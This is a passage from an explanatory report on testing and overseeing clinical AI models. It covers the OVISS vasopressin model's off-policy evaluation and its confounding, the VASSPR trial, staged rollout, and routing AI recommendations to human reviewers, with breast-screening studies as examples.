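| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less |
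| Gᵢ | The patient's total reward |
| V | The estimated average reward if doctors had followed the rule |

Suppose the model recommends starting a drug, and 20% of doctors would start it for a patient in that condition. A patient whose doctor starts it gets a ratio of 1 divided by 0.2, or 5, and represents five similar patients. A patient whose doctor waits gets a ratio of zero. The estimate multiplies each patient's ratios across decisions, so a single zero removes the patient's whole record, however well the care matched the model's recommendations at other times.

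The number of usable records therefore falls quickly as the sequence of decisions gets longer. The table assumes 10,000 patients, 24 hourly decisions each, and the same chance of a match every hour.

| Chance of a match each hour | Records that match throughout | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 800 (8%) | 12.5 |
| 80% | About 47 (0.5%) | 212 |
| 70% | About 2 (0.02%) | 5,220 |

At 70% agreement, which sounds respectable, two patients would determine the result for all 10,000.

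In real data the weights also differ between patients. The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how many equally weighted records would carry about as much information:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If all matching records have the same weight, the effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of matching records. If ten records match but one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the ESS is about 1.2. Estimating a death rate of around a third to within three percentage points requires an ESS of roughly 940. Reaching that would require about 12,000 patients with 90% agreement at each of 24 decisions, or almost five million with 70% agreement.

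Errors in the estimate of b also multiply. If doctors match the rule 90% of the time for a certain kind of patient, but the researchers estimate 85%, those patients' weights are almost four times too large after 24 decisions, even if the database is large.

### What OVISS found

The vasopressin model comes from the OVISS study, which covered 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients elsewhere. They used up to 120 hours of each patient's record from the start of shock.

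Overall, 87% of patients would receive vasopressin under the model, compared with 31% in practice, but there were large differences between hospitals. The doses below are the median norepinephrine doses, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, at which vasopressin was started.

| Records | Patients | Started by doctors | Started by the model | Dose, doctors | Dose, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
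| One Boston hospital | 3,056 | 1,485 | 2,649 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 208 hospitals across the US | 910 | 179 | 813 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania | 6,251 | 1,522 | 5,422 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All | 10,217 | 3,186 | 8,884 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the California hospitals where the model learned its rule, doctors who used vasopressin started it at a median dose of only 0.14. The same recommendation can therefore depart from usual practice in Pittsburgh but be fairly ordinary in San Francisco. A hospital has to compare the model's recommendations with its own practice before it can tell how much following them would change.

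Few patients' records here match the model's recommendations to give vasopressin. At least 5,698 patients would have received the drug under the model's rule but never got it. Doctors gave it to another 2,362 patients for whom the model recommended it, but only 338 of them, or 14%, started it in the recommended hour.

The model's estimated reward under weighted importance sampling was nonetheless 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian test patients, the estimated advantage was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the model could have been much worse than the doctors or much better. The main article gives no effective sample size for either estimate.

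The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose. Murray and colleagues give some of the values, such as −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. They point out that small hourly rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. This is a particular concern with vasopressin, because randomised trials show that drugs of this type reduce the need for norepinephrine but provide only weak evidence that they lower mortality. A model could therefore earn points for starting the drug early even if no additional patient survived. Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a reward in which the small gains can never exceed the penalty for death.

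The discount factor also affects the model's objective. OVISS set it at 0.99, so a death 24 hours later counts for 79% of its full penalty. At 0.95 it counts for 29%, and at 0.90 for 8%. Murray and colleagues consider even 0.90 strongly weighted towards the long term, which seems wrong for hourly decisions because a death the next day would hardly count.

The most widely quoted result came from a separate calculation, in which the researchers recorded whether the doctor's action matched the model's in each hour and then related matching to death in hospital. The odds of death were lower when care matched, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). In a group where 33% would otherwise die, about 28.5% would die if following the model accounted for the whole difference.

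That is a large effect for a change in timing. Murray and colleagues cite pooled randomised trials in which patients given vasopressin-type drugs at all had a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) compared with patients not given them. VASST, an earlier randomised trial, provides some support for an effect of timing. Vasopressin seemed to help patients with less severe shock, though the statistical evidence for a difference between the groups was weak.

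### Whether sicker patients explain the result

*Confounding* occurs when another factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. The norepinephrine dose at which doctors start vasopressin is an example, because they give more norepinephrine to sicker patients. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* reports that patients who started vasopressin at 28 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute had nearly double the odds of death of those who started at 9, but the time since shock began made no significant difference after adjustment for severity. Patients on high doses may have died more often because they were sicker, not because their doctors waited too long.

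A smaller study shows how the same problem can make a much simpler rule look good. A hospital protocol required doctors to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25, and not before. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports that, among 155 patients, 30.6% died when care followed the protocol and 52.6% when it did not. But patients with mild shock who never needed that much norepinephrine and never received vasopressin counted as treated according to protocol, and such patients tend to survive anyway. The difference remained after adjustment for several measures of severity, but de Nadal warns that confounding could still explain it.

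That study also linked starting below 0.25 to more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, although only 19 patients in the comparison started that early. OVISS typically recommends starting at 0.20. Each study found lower mortality when doctors followed its rule, even though the two rules conflict for many patients.

OVISS used *inverse probability weighting* to reduce confounding. This method gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unexpected given their recorded condition, so that the groups become similar on everything in the records. It cannot balance unrecorded factors. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and Murray and colleagues add that antibiotics, culture results and other drugs that raise blood pressure were also missing.

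Kalimouttou and colleagues ran three kinds of check for hidden confounding. One was the *E-value*, the strength that a hidden factor would need in order to explain the whole result:

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

R is the relative risk, inverted if it is below 1. Because death was common in these patients, the usual approximation for R is the square root of the odds ratio. Inverting 0.81 and taking the square root gives R = 1.11 and E = 1.46, the figure in the article. A hidden factor that made matching care 1.46 times as likely and improved survival by a similar ratio could explain the entire association. By the same formula, a small factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The researchers themselves raise the possibility that an attentive team that notices deterioration sooner might both start vasopressin earlier and save more patients in other ways.

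When the analysis also included information about hospitals and intensive care units, the odds ratio in the Pennsylvania records was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The odds ratio was still below 1, but the interval included 1, so the result was no longer clearly different from no effect.

Finally, they ran two *falsification tests*, which look for associations that should not exist. Matching the model should not affect whether a death falls in an odd or an even hour, and they found no significant link (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This test can expose a fault in the method, but it would miss a hidden difference in severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours. The other test examined a rule of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began. They found no significant association with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30), so the study's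 data gave no sign that starting early in everyone saves lives.

The result also depended on design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour steps, or with equal weight for every part of the reward, the association was no longer statistically significant. The effect may still exist, but a hospital should hesitate to change treatment based on a result that depends on whether the analysts used one-hour or two-hour steps.

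### What else can go wrong in the records

The model describes a patient's changing condition through 14 variables and treats patients with the same values alike. Murray and colleagues call the resulting error *state aliasing*. For example, two patients may both be receiving norepinephrine at 0.20. One was at 0.05 two hours ago and is getting worse, while the other was at 0.50 and is recovering. A doctor would treat them differently, but a model without information about trends may treat them the same.

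The comparison with simple rules was also weak. OVISS compared its model with rules such as starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7, and these rules did worse than the doctors. Murray and colleagues consider such rules irrelevant to current care and suggest fairer ones, including starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.25 or six hours after shock begins. If a simple rule performs as well as the model, a hospital should use the rule, since clinicians can check it.

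They also doubt that researchers can use OVISS's criteria to identify septic shock reliably in two of the test databases. Small differences in how researchers date the start of sepsis can produce quite different groups of patients.

OVISS grouped data by the hour and averaged repeated measurements, which can mix measurements from before and after a treatment. If a doctor starts a drug at ten past the hour and the hourly average includes blood pressures from the next 50 minutes, the patient's recorded condition "before treatment" already reflects some of the drug's effect. A model trained on such data learns from information that no doctor has when deciding on treatment. Developers can avoid this by using only measurements taken before each decision, and a hospital should ask them to show that they did.

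### The vasopressin trial of 2026

In October 2026, researchers at Intermountain Health, an American hospital group, reported a study of 3,959 adults with septic shock at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), starting vasopressin early did not improve survival, shorten hospital stays or improve recovery over 28 days. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with early treatment, but the researchers found that this did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter most to patients. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) describes the study, published in *JAMA*, as randomised.

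*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, by Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), describes the design of VASSPR, a trial that compared two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin. Hospitals started it when the dose of other blood pressure drugs reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Each hospital began with a randomly chosen threshold and then alternated monthly between the two. Because every hospital used both, differences between hospitals could not easily distort the comparison.

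The hospitals built the current threshold into their standard orders for septic shock, and nurses started vasopressin when a patient reached it. Doctors could still choose another threshold or withhold the drug. PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* therefore lists the intervention as a change in professionals' behaviour. The trial tested what happens when a hospital recommends starting early, including when doctors decline.

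VASSPR involved no AI model, so it did not test the rule from OVISS.

| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| What decides when to start | The patient's condition, assessed every hour | One threshold for every patient |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start | Median 0.20, middle half from 0.08 to 0.45 | 0.1 or 0.4 |
| Source of evidence | Past records | Random assignment of hospitals |
| Result for mortality | Odds ratio 0.81 when care matched the rule | No significant difference at 28 days |

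### What the trial shows about OVISS

In a quarter of the patients for whom it recommended vasopressin, the model did so only once norepinephrine had reached at least 0.45, which is above both thresholds in VASSPR. Early treatment might benefit some patients and harm others, with the two effects cancelling out. The model could therefore in principle help by choosing the right moment for each patient, even if a single early threshold does not help on average.

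The VASSPR trial does undermine a simpler reading of OVISS. CHEST Physician's *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* presented the association found in OVISS as an effect, and a commentator quoted there took the study to show that outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier and at much lower norepinephrine doses. VASSPR tested roughly that claim and found no such benefit.

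The trial was also large enough to be informative. Peltan and colleagues had expected 2,050 patients, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%. With almost twice as many, the trial could probably detect a fall of about four percentage points. The odds ratio in OVISS would correspond to a fall of about 4.5 points at the same starting mortality. A non-significant result still does not prove that the strategies are equal. Roughly 30% of the expected patients would never have reached even the lower threshold, and doctors who ignored the assigned strategy would have made any real difference harder to detect.

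If the model does save lives, the benefit must come from its choice of patients or of the exact hour. Its choice of patients probably explains little, since it recommends vasopressin for 87% of them. The other possibility is the hour, but the association weakened when the researchers used two-hour steps. Confounding therefore seems more likely than before to explain much of the result in OVISS, although only a trial of the rule itself could settle this.

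### From records to a trial

A hospital that still wants to use a model after studying the records can proceed in stages, each of which answers a different question.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Whether the rule looks promising and how far it departs from local practice | Whether following it causes better outcomes | Too few matching records, or a result that depends on arbitrary settings |
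| Silent trial | Whether the model works on live data and what it would recommend | How clinicians would respond, or whether patients would benefit | Missing or late data, or unstable or dangerous recommendations |
| Supervised use | How clinicians use the model, and whether obvious harms occur | Whether a change in outcomes is due to the model | Serious harm, or approval without real review |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better when clinicians have the model | Which individual recommendations were right | Clear harm, or little chance of a useful benefit |

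In a *silent trial*, the model runs on data from current patients while the hospital hides its output from the clinicians treating them. This shows what the model recommends with the information available at the time, whereas old records don't always show when information became available. A lactate result time-stamped 10.00 may not have reached the system until 10.40, and a nurse may have entered a drug dose an hour after changing it.

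Testing the model before use also shows how much work it would create. Among 100 patients with septic shock in an intensive care unit with typical American practice, the vasopressin model would recommend the drug for about 87, while doctors would give it to about 31. The model would therefore recommend vasopressin for at least 56 patients whose doctors would never give it to them, and each of those cases would need someone's attention. The hospital can also count how often the recommendation changes from one hour to the next, and clinicians who are not treating the patients can look for dangerous recommendations.

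Finding no dangerous recommendations is only limited reassurance. If reviewers examine 300 recommendations and find none dangerous, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. At that rate, a model that makes 10,000 recommendations a year would make about 100 dangerous ones.

A silent trial of a diagnostic model can also measure its accuracy if enough patients have a confirmatory test. Doctors normally order ultrasounds for patients they already suspect of heart failure, so the heart-tracing model's accuracy among those patients may not hold for everyone else. Offering the scan to a random sample of the others would give a less biased estimate. In a silent trial of a treatment model, patients still receive what their doctors choose. A silent trial of the vasopressin model would therefore provide more up-to-date records but no direct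 evidence that following the model saves lives.

Silent testing is also ethically difficult, because hiding a result could harm the patient if the model flags a probable cancer that nobody else has noticed. Before the test starts, the hospital should decide which findings would justify telling the treating team, and assign someone outside that team to watch for them. Telling the team often would change the patients' care and spoil the test.

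In *supervised use*, the treating clinician sees each recommendation and must approve it before anyone acts on it. This stage is the first to show how the model affects decisions about real patients, though simulation studies with intensive care doctors can find some problems earlier. It makes sense to begin in one unit, when a senior doctor is present, and to exclude patients with known reasons to avoid the treatment. For example, VASSPR's pop-up reminders did not appear when the record contained signs of a condition that might change the balance of risk and benefit.

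Outcomes during supervised use are easy to misread. Suppose doctors accept the recommendation for 60 patients and reject it for 40, and the 60 do better. The model may have been right, or the doctors may have rejected its recommendation for the patients who were already dying. Comparing this year's patients with last year's is not much more reliable, since staffing, infections and other treatments also change.

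A *randomised trial* removes most of this doubt by letting chance decide who gets care with the model. If the trial randomises individual patients and the same doctors treat both groups, a doctor who sees the model's advice for one patient may start treating the next one differently. Randomising whole hospitals or units, as VASSPR did, reduces this problem, though doctors may carry habits over when their hospital switches groups.

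For vasopressin, such a trial should include a group treated according to a simple threshold as well as a group receiving usual care. If patients did better with the model than with usual care but no better than with the threshold, the hospital would have no reason to use the model.

A trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 30%, which is more than most hospitals could recruit in many years. If clinicians override half of the recommendations that would change care, the average effect roughly halves and the trial needs about four times as many patients. That smaller effect is still the right one to measure, because a hospital wants to know what happens when its own clinicians use the model, and a model they mostly ignore will do little for patients.

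Electronic records have made large trials more practical. VASSPR collected most of its data from routine care. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot, planned for about 300 patients, in which decision support in the record system randomly assigns patients to early or standard treatment. The same approach could assign patients to care with or without an AI model.

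### Deciding when to stop

Before each stage begins, a hospital should write down its criteria for stopping. Otherwise, people who have spent a year installing a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The people who apply the criteria should not have bought or built the model.

In VASSPR, an independent board reviewed safety every six months. It also examined the effect on deaths once, in January 2025, under a rule that allowed early stopping for benefit only if the evidence was very strong. Such a rule reduces the risk of stopping because of an apparent benefit that is due to chance. Stopping for harm should require less evidence, because a hospital can always return to usual care, whereas continuing exposes more patients to possible harm.

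A hospital that stops testing a model can return to it later. If the laboratory feed is slow, for example, the hospital can repair it and repeat the silent trial. If the developer retrains the model or changes its inputs, the earlier results may no longer apply, so the hospital should repeat at least the analysis of records and the silent trial. Even a model that passes every stage needs monitoring after launch.

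New evidence from elsewhere can also be a reason to stop. Before October 2026, a hospital could reasonably have considered supervised use of the vasopressin model, because the association was consistent across three sets of records and no large trial had tested when to start the drug. VASSPR made that case much weaker. Waiting appears safe for the average patient, the drug costs money, and nobody has shown that the model can identify the patients who should not wait. A hospital could still run the model silently or join a randomised trial of it, but for now it has no good reason to let the model's recommendations change treatment outside such a trial.

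## Deciding who reviews which recommendation

A hospital cannot give every recommendation the same attention. The vasopressin model's recommendations alone would differ from the doctors' decisions for more than half of patients with septic shock, too many for a specialist panel to review each one. The hospital needs *routing*, a rule for who or what handles each recommendation next. The rule should depend on how far the recommendation departs from established practice, whether the model was trained on data from similar patients, and how much harm a mistake would do.

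### Three sizes of departure

| Size of departure | Vasopressin example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Within guidelines | Start because blood pressure is still too low on norepinephrine at 0.30 | The guideline and the trials behind it |
| Outside guidelines, but within the range of what doctors do | Start at 0.14, the median dose in the Californian hospitals | How similar patients fared when their doctors did this |
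| Outside both | Start in a patient whose blood pressure is adequate without norepinephrine (an invented case) | Very little, since neither trials nor records cover the decision |

A recommendation consistent with guidelines may still surprise the treating doctor, because doctors do not follow every guideline. The lack of an explanation from the AI matters less in this case, since the doctor can read a published argument for the same action.

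Because practice varies widely between hospitals, it makes sense to check each recommendation against both local and national records. If only the local doctors find the advice strange, they can at least call a colleague at a hospital where it is routine.

### How software measures a departure

To check recommendations against guidelines, staff translate the guidelines into conditions that software can test against the patient's record. This works for a rule with a fixed dose or laboratory value. Many guidelines are too imprecise to translate this way, and the safest course is to treat unclear cases as outside the guidelines.

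Software compares a recommendation with practice by estimating how often clinicians chose the same action in similar patients. Off-policy evaluation also uses this probability, which is b in the formula for weighting records.

1. The hospital collects past decisions from before the model's launch, with only the information that clinicians had at the time.
2. Analysts fit a statistical model that predicts what clinicians did, whether or not it was best. Alternatively, the software picks out the few hundred past patients who most resemble the current one.
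3. The software reports the share of these patients who received the recommended action, and how many patients the estimate rests on.
4. It compares that share with a cut-off that the hospital has chosen, such as 5%.

Suppose 12 of 200 similar patients received the drug. That is 6%, but the statistical uncertainty runs from about 3.5% to 10%, so the true share could be below 5%. If none of 20 similar patients received it, the true share could still be around 15%. The software should then report that there are too few comparable patients, not that doctors never give them the drug.

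The estimate can also mislead when the software's data omit the doctors' reasons. For example, 10% of patients with some infection might have received an unusual antibiotic because they were allergic to the usual one, but their doctors noted the allergy only in free text. The software would report 10% for a patient without the allergy, although hardly any doctor would choose that antibiotic for them.

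After launch, doctors who follow the model add its recommendations to the records, so a departure from ordinary practice gradually comes to look ordinary. Using only decisions from before the launch avoids this problem, but those records slowly go out of date.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

An ordinary recommendation can be unreliable if the patient is unlike anyone the model learned from. The simplest safeguard is a list of cases the model should not assess. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested a Google tool on mammograms from two London screening centres. The tool did not read the scans of 8.7% of the women, for example because they had breast implants or more than the usual four images. In practice, two people would still have to read those scans.

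Software can also measure how much a patient differs from the most similar patients in the training data, and flag the patient if that difference is larger than it was for, say, 99% of the training patients. Another method is to train several models on different samples of the data and flag patients for whom the models give different results.

These checks can miss differences unrelated to the patient. Only 0.9% of the images used to train the Google tool came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the English programme. In the Siemens images, the share of cancers detected was 5.7 percentage points lower when screening used the tool than when two people did the screening, though with only 35 cancers this could be chance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran the tool at 12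 NHS sites, without letting it influence care, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate its thresholds. A hospital therefore needs to monitor inputs and scores across all patients, as well as checking individual patients.

### Where a recommendation can go

| Route | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | The advice is within guidelines or easy to reverse | The clinician may simply defend their first plan |
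| Second clinician | The advice is outside guidelines, but some doctors do the same | A colleague who sees the model's answer first may not judge independently |
| Specialist panel | The advice is outside both, the stakes are high and the decision can wait | The panel is slow and has no more access to the model's reasons |
| Confirmatory test | A safe test can show fairly soon whether the advice is right | False alarms lead to unnecessary tests |
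| Not shown | The patient is unlike the training data, inputs are missing, or nobody competent can review the advice in time | Some of the hidden advice would have been right |

The treating clinician often knows what the record leaves out, such as how the patient looks or what the family wants. A second clinician is less committed to the original plan, and their opinion is most useful if they examine the case before learning what the treating clinician or the model concluded.

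A specialist panel may know of little-known evidence, and it means one doctor does not bear sole responsibility for an unusual decision. But the panel still has no explanation of the recommendation to examine. If the treatment falls outside both guidelines and practice, the records also contain no comparable patients, so the panel will usually have to refuse the recommendation or propose a trial.

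Some of these routes are too slow for urgent decisions. A panel cannot meet every hour to decide about vasopressin, and no test can show whether starting it now is better than waiting. The doctors at the bedside must therefore review the recommendation themselves, with little evidence to judge it by. This is one more reason to hide the model's recommendations outside a trial.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) argues that human oversight is most meaningful before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and much less so as a nominal final check. A second oncologist should therefore review an unusual chemotherapy plan before anyone tells the patient about it, while the plan is still easy to change.

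Reviewers of single cases cannot notice everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that several people share. An operator may watch single outputs while an expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that front-line staff and developers communicate. Someone must also be responsible for the rule that assigns recommendations to reviewers. If panels approve nearly every recommendation of a certain kind, that person can move that kind to a route with less review.

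### How much the software may do by itself

Whoever assigns reviewers must also decide whether software may carry out its own recommendation. Liu (2026) proposes a five-level scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the norepinephrine dose and its trend |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend starting vasopressin |
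| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order for a doctor to sign |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Adjust the dose within limits that doctors set beforehand |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the patient's blood pressure over days and adapt the plan |

At A2 and above, the software prepares actions that a computer can execute. A person must give explicit, informed authorisation in each case at A2, but the software can act without it at A3. The levels apply to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can be at A1 for one drug and A3 for another. Liu does not treat reaching a higher level as a goal, and considers that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate.

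A hospital needs both Liu's scale, which measures authority, and the three sizes of departure, which measure how unusual the advice is. It could reasonably allow A3 for a routine dose adjustment within guidelines and keep anything outside guidelines at A1 or A2. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) similarly recommends setting approval limits for each task according to the consequences of an error. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should grow with autonomy, so hospitals have no settled standard to copy.

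### How a system learns when to defer

People can write all of these rules by hand, but a system can also learn from past cases when to pass a decision to a clinician. Researchers call this *learning to defer*.

1. Researchers collect cases for which they know the patient's data, the right answer, and what a clinician decided without seeing the model's output.
2. They train a model to predict the right answer and estimate its own chance of error.
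3. They train a second model to estimate how likely a clinician is to get the same case wrong. Some systems train both together, so that the first can specialise in cases that clinicians find hard.
4. For each new case, the system compares the two chances of error. It defers if the clinician is likely to do better by a margin that justifies the clinician's time.
5. Researchers test the whole arrangement on cases that played no part in training.

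This differs from a simpler rule that defers whenever the model's confidence is low. In the invented cases below, the simple rule defers when the model's chance of error exceeds 20%, and the learned rule defers when the clinician's chance of error is at least two percentage points lower than the model's.

| Model's chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | Simple rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
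| 10% | 3% | Use the model | Defer |
| 30% | 40% | Defer | Use the model |
| 3% | 2% | Use the model | Use the model |

In the second row, the simple rule hands a hard case to someone who is even more likely to get it wrong.

Learning to defer suits diagnosis better than treatment, because researchers rarely know which treatment would have been right for a past patient. Large departures are also rare, so the system has few to learn from. And clinicians who receive only the difficult cases may perform differently from the clinicians in the training data.

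Language models can also choose when to defer, but different models often make different choices in the same situation. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 synthetic cases, presenting each case with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the available information. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. They did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 situations, including 37 of the 50 where they had all the information. One model, Qwen 3.8 27B, asked for another fact in half of the cases where none remained.

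Separating "ask" from "defer" is still useful, since a missing blood test calls for a nurse and a hard judgement calls for a specialist. But giving Qwen the extra option prevented some right diagnoses as well as some wrong ones, compared with a version that could only diagnose or abstain. Stronger models from OpenAI and Google may defer more sensibly than the ones in this test. Until somebody shows that they do, a hospital should not let a language model decide whether a person reviews its advice.

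### The alert in German breast screening

Breast screening provides the best data on how to assign reviews, because radiologists read very large numbers of scans under fixed rules and programmes later record which women had cancer. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

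*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each scan, and each chose whether to use software from the company Vara. At least one of them used it for 260,739 women.

The software gave each examination a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and applied two thresholds. It tagged the roughly 60% of examinations below the lower threshold as normal. About 1.5% scored above the upper threshold. If the radiologist had already judged one of these normal, an alert called the *safety net* marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software showed neither a tag nor an alert for the uncertain cases in between, so PRAIM also tested withholding a recommendation on a large scale.

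| Stage of the safety net | Women | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% of all 260,739 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Recall for further tests | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer | 204 | 38% |

The alert therefore took up radiologists' time for fewer than 1% of women, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Much of this efficiency comes from reviewing only the scans on which the radiologist and the software disagree, since an alert adds little when both find a scan suspicious.

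Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That is probably true of most of them, though the other radiologist might have caught a few. The detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with the software. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so the safety net could account for most of the difference in detection. However, 61 of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous, and finding more of it may lead to unnecessary treatment.

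PRAIM was not randomised. Some radiologists used the software for scans tagged as normal and switched to another viewer for the rest, so more of the cancers ended up in the comparison group. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, corrected for this statistically. Their result held up in several further checks, but a correction of that size leaves more doubt than a randomised comparison would.

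The outcomes of the 1,156 women whose radiologists rejected the alert are still unknown. Some rejections spared healthy women further tests, and others may have delayed a diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues planned to distinguish these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

The normal tag raises the opposite question of whether anyone needs to read the scan at all. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting AI act alone on some cases and only support clinicians in the others. In PRAIM, radiologists sent 8,032 scans to the consensus conference despite a normal tag, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group and recalls 15% lower. Reading work would have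 fallen by more than half. The screening programme, not the radiologist reading that day, should decide whether that is worth missing 20 cancers among 260,739 women.

### Cancers that reviewers dismissed

In the London study, Warren and colleagues could follow up the flags that reviewers rejected because they used old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. The Google tool replaced the second reader, and pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers arbitrated the cases that needed it. The study did not affect the women's care.

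The pairs correctly overruled the tool in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it flagged a woman without cancer. They also dismissed its flags for 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. Routine screening had found 13 of these cancers at the time, symptoms revealed 28 before the next screening round, and that round found the other 52. About one in 26 dismissed flags was therefore correct.

Arbitration removed most of the tool's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader or the tool had flagged 34% of the next-round cancers. Afterwards, only 8% were still flagged. The same step also cut the share of women without cancer who faced a recall from 11.8% to 3.2%, which is what arbitration is meant to do.

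Some of these dismissals are easy to understand. The researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the tool had marked the wrong place, so a reviewer who saw nothing suspicious there was right. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with harmless areas. But in 24 women it had marked only the cancer, and the reviewers still dismissed the mark.

Earlier mammograms may have contributed. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases. An area that has looked the same for three years seems harmless, and the readers knew that the tool did not use earlier images. They also saw only boxes on the scan, with no score to show how strong each suspicion was.

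GEMINI, a live study in Scotland, found similar reasons. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people read each scan as usual. If they did not recall the woman but the AI tool would have, two or three reviewers looked at the scan again. The reviewers dismissed 1,290 of 1,345 flags, and in 54% of the dismissals they noted no important change since the previous mammogram.

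| | PRAIM | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|
| When reviewers saw the flag | After one radiologist called the scan normal | After the usual reading by two people ended without a recall |
| Flags shown per 1,000 women | 9 | 124 |
| Flags that led to a recall | 24% | 4% |
| Flags that led to a cancer diagnosis | 9% | 0.8% |
| Cancers found this way per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.0 |

GEMINI's reviewers saw about 14 times as many flags per woman as PRAIM's radiologists, for a similar number of cancers. The comparison is rough because the tools, countries and workflows differ, but it suggests that lowering the alert threshold mostly adds work. Still, GEMINI's reviews were quick. The timed reviews took at most about 18 hours in total, or less than two hours per cancer, for each of the two or three people present. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration before the AI flag prompted another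 review.

### When a test should replace the reviewer

A human reviewer is a useful filter only if they can see at least part of what the model detected, which they often can in mammography. If the London programme had recalled every woman whose flag the reviewers dismissed, it would have tested about 26 women for each cancer found, at best, compared with its usual five. The yield could have been even lower, because some of the next-round cancers might have been too small for further tests to find.

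In GEMINI, human reviewers first chose 55 women from the 1,345 flags, and further examination then found cancer in 11 of them, again one in five.

Having a doctor filter the heart-tracing model's flags makes little sense, because the doctor cannot see what the model detected. Sending flagged patients straight to ultrasound found one case for every three to five scans. A doctor who first excluded patients who seemed well would save some scans but might remove the very patients the model is meant to find. The doctor can still exclude patients who already have a diagnosis or are too ill to benefit from another one.

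Between these two routes, a programme could send only its strongest flags directly to a test. Warren and colleagues suggest this when the tool has very high confidence, and mention extra imaging or earlier follow-up as other options. Direct testing seems sensible if the programme has checked the tool's confidence against later diagnoses. The programme should also plan for negative tests, including who decides when to test again, because a flagged pancreatic cancer may still be too small to see.

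### A prescription that doctors could veto

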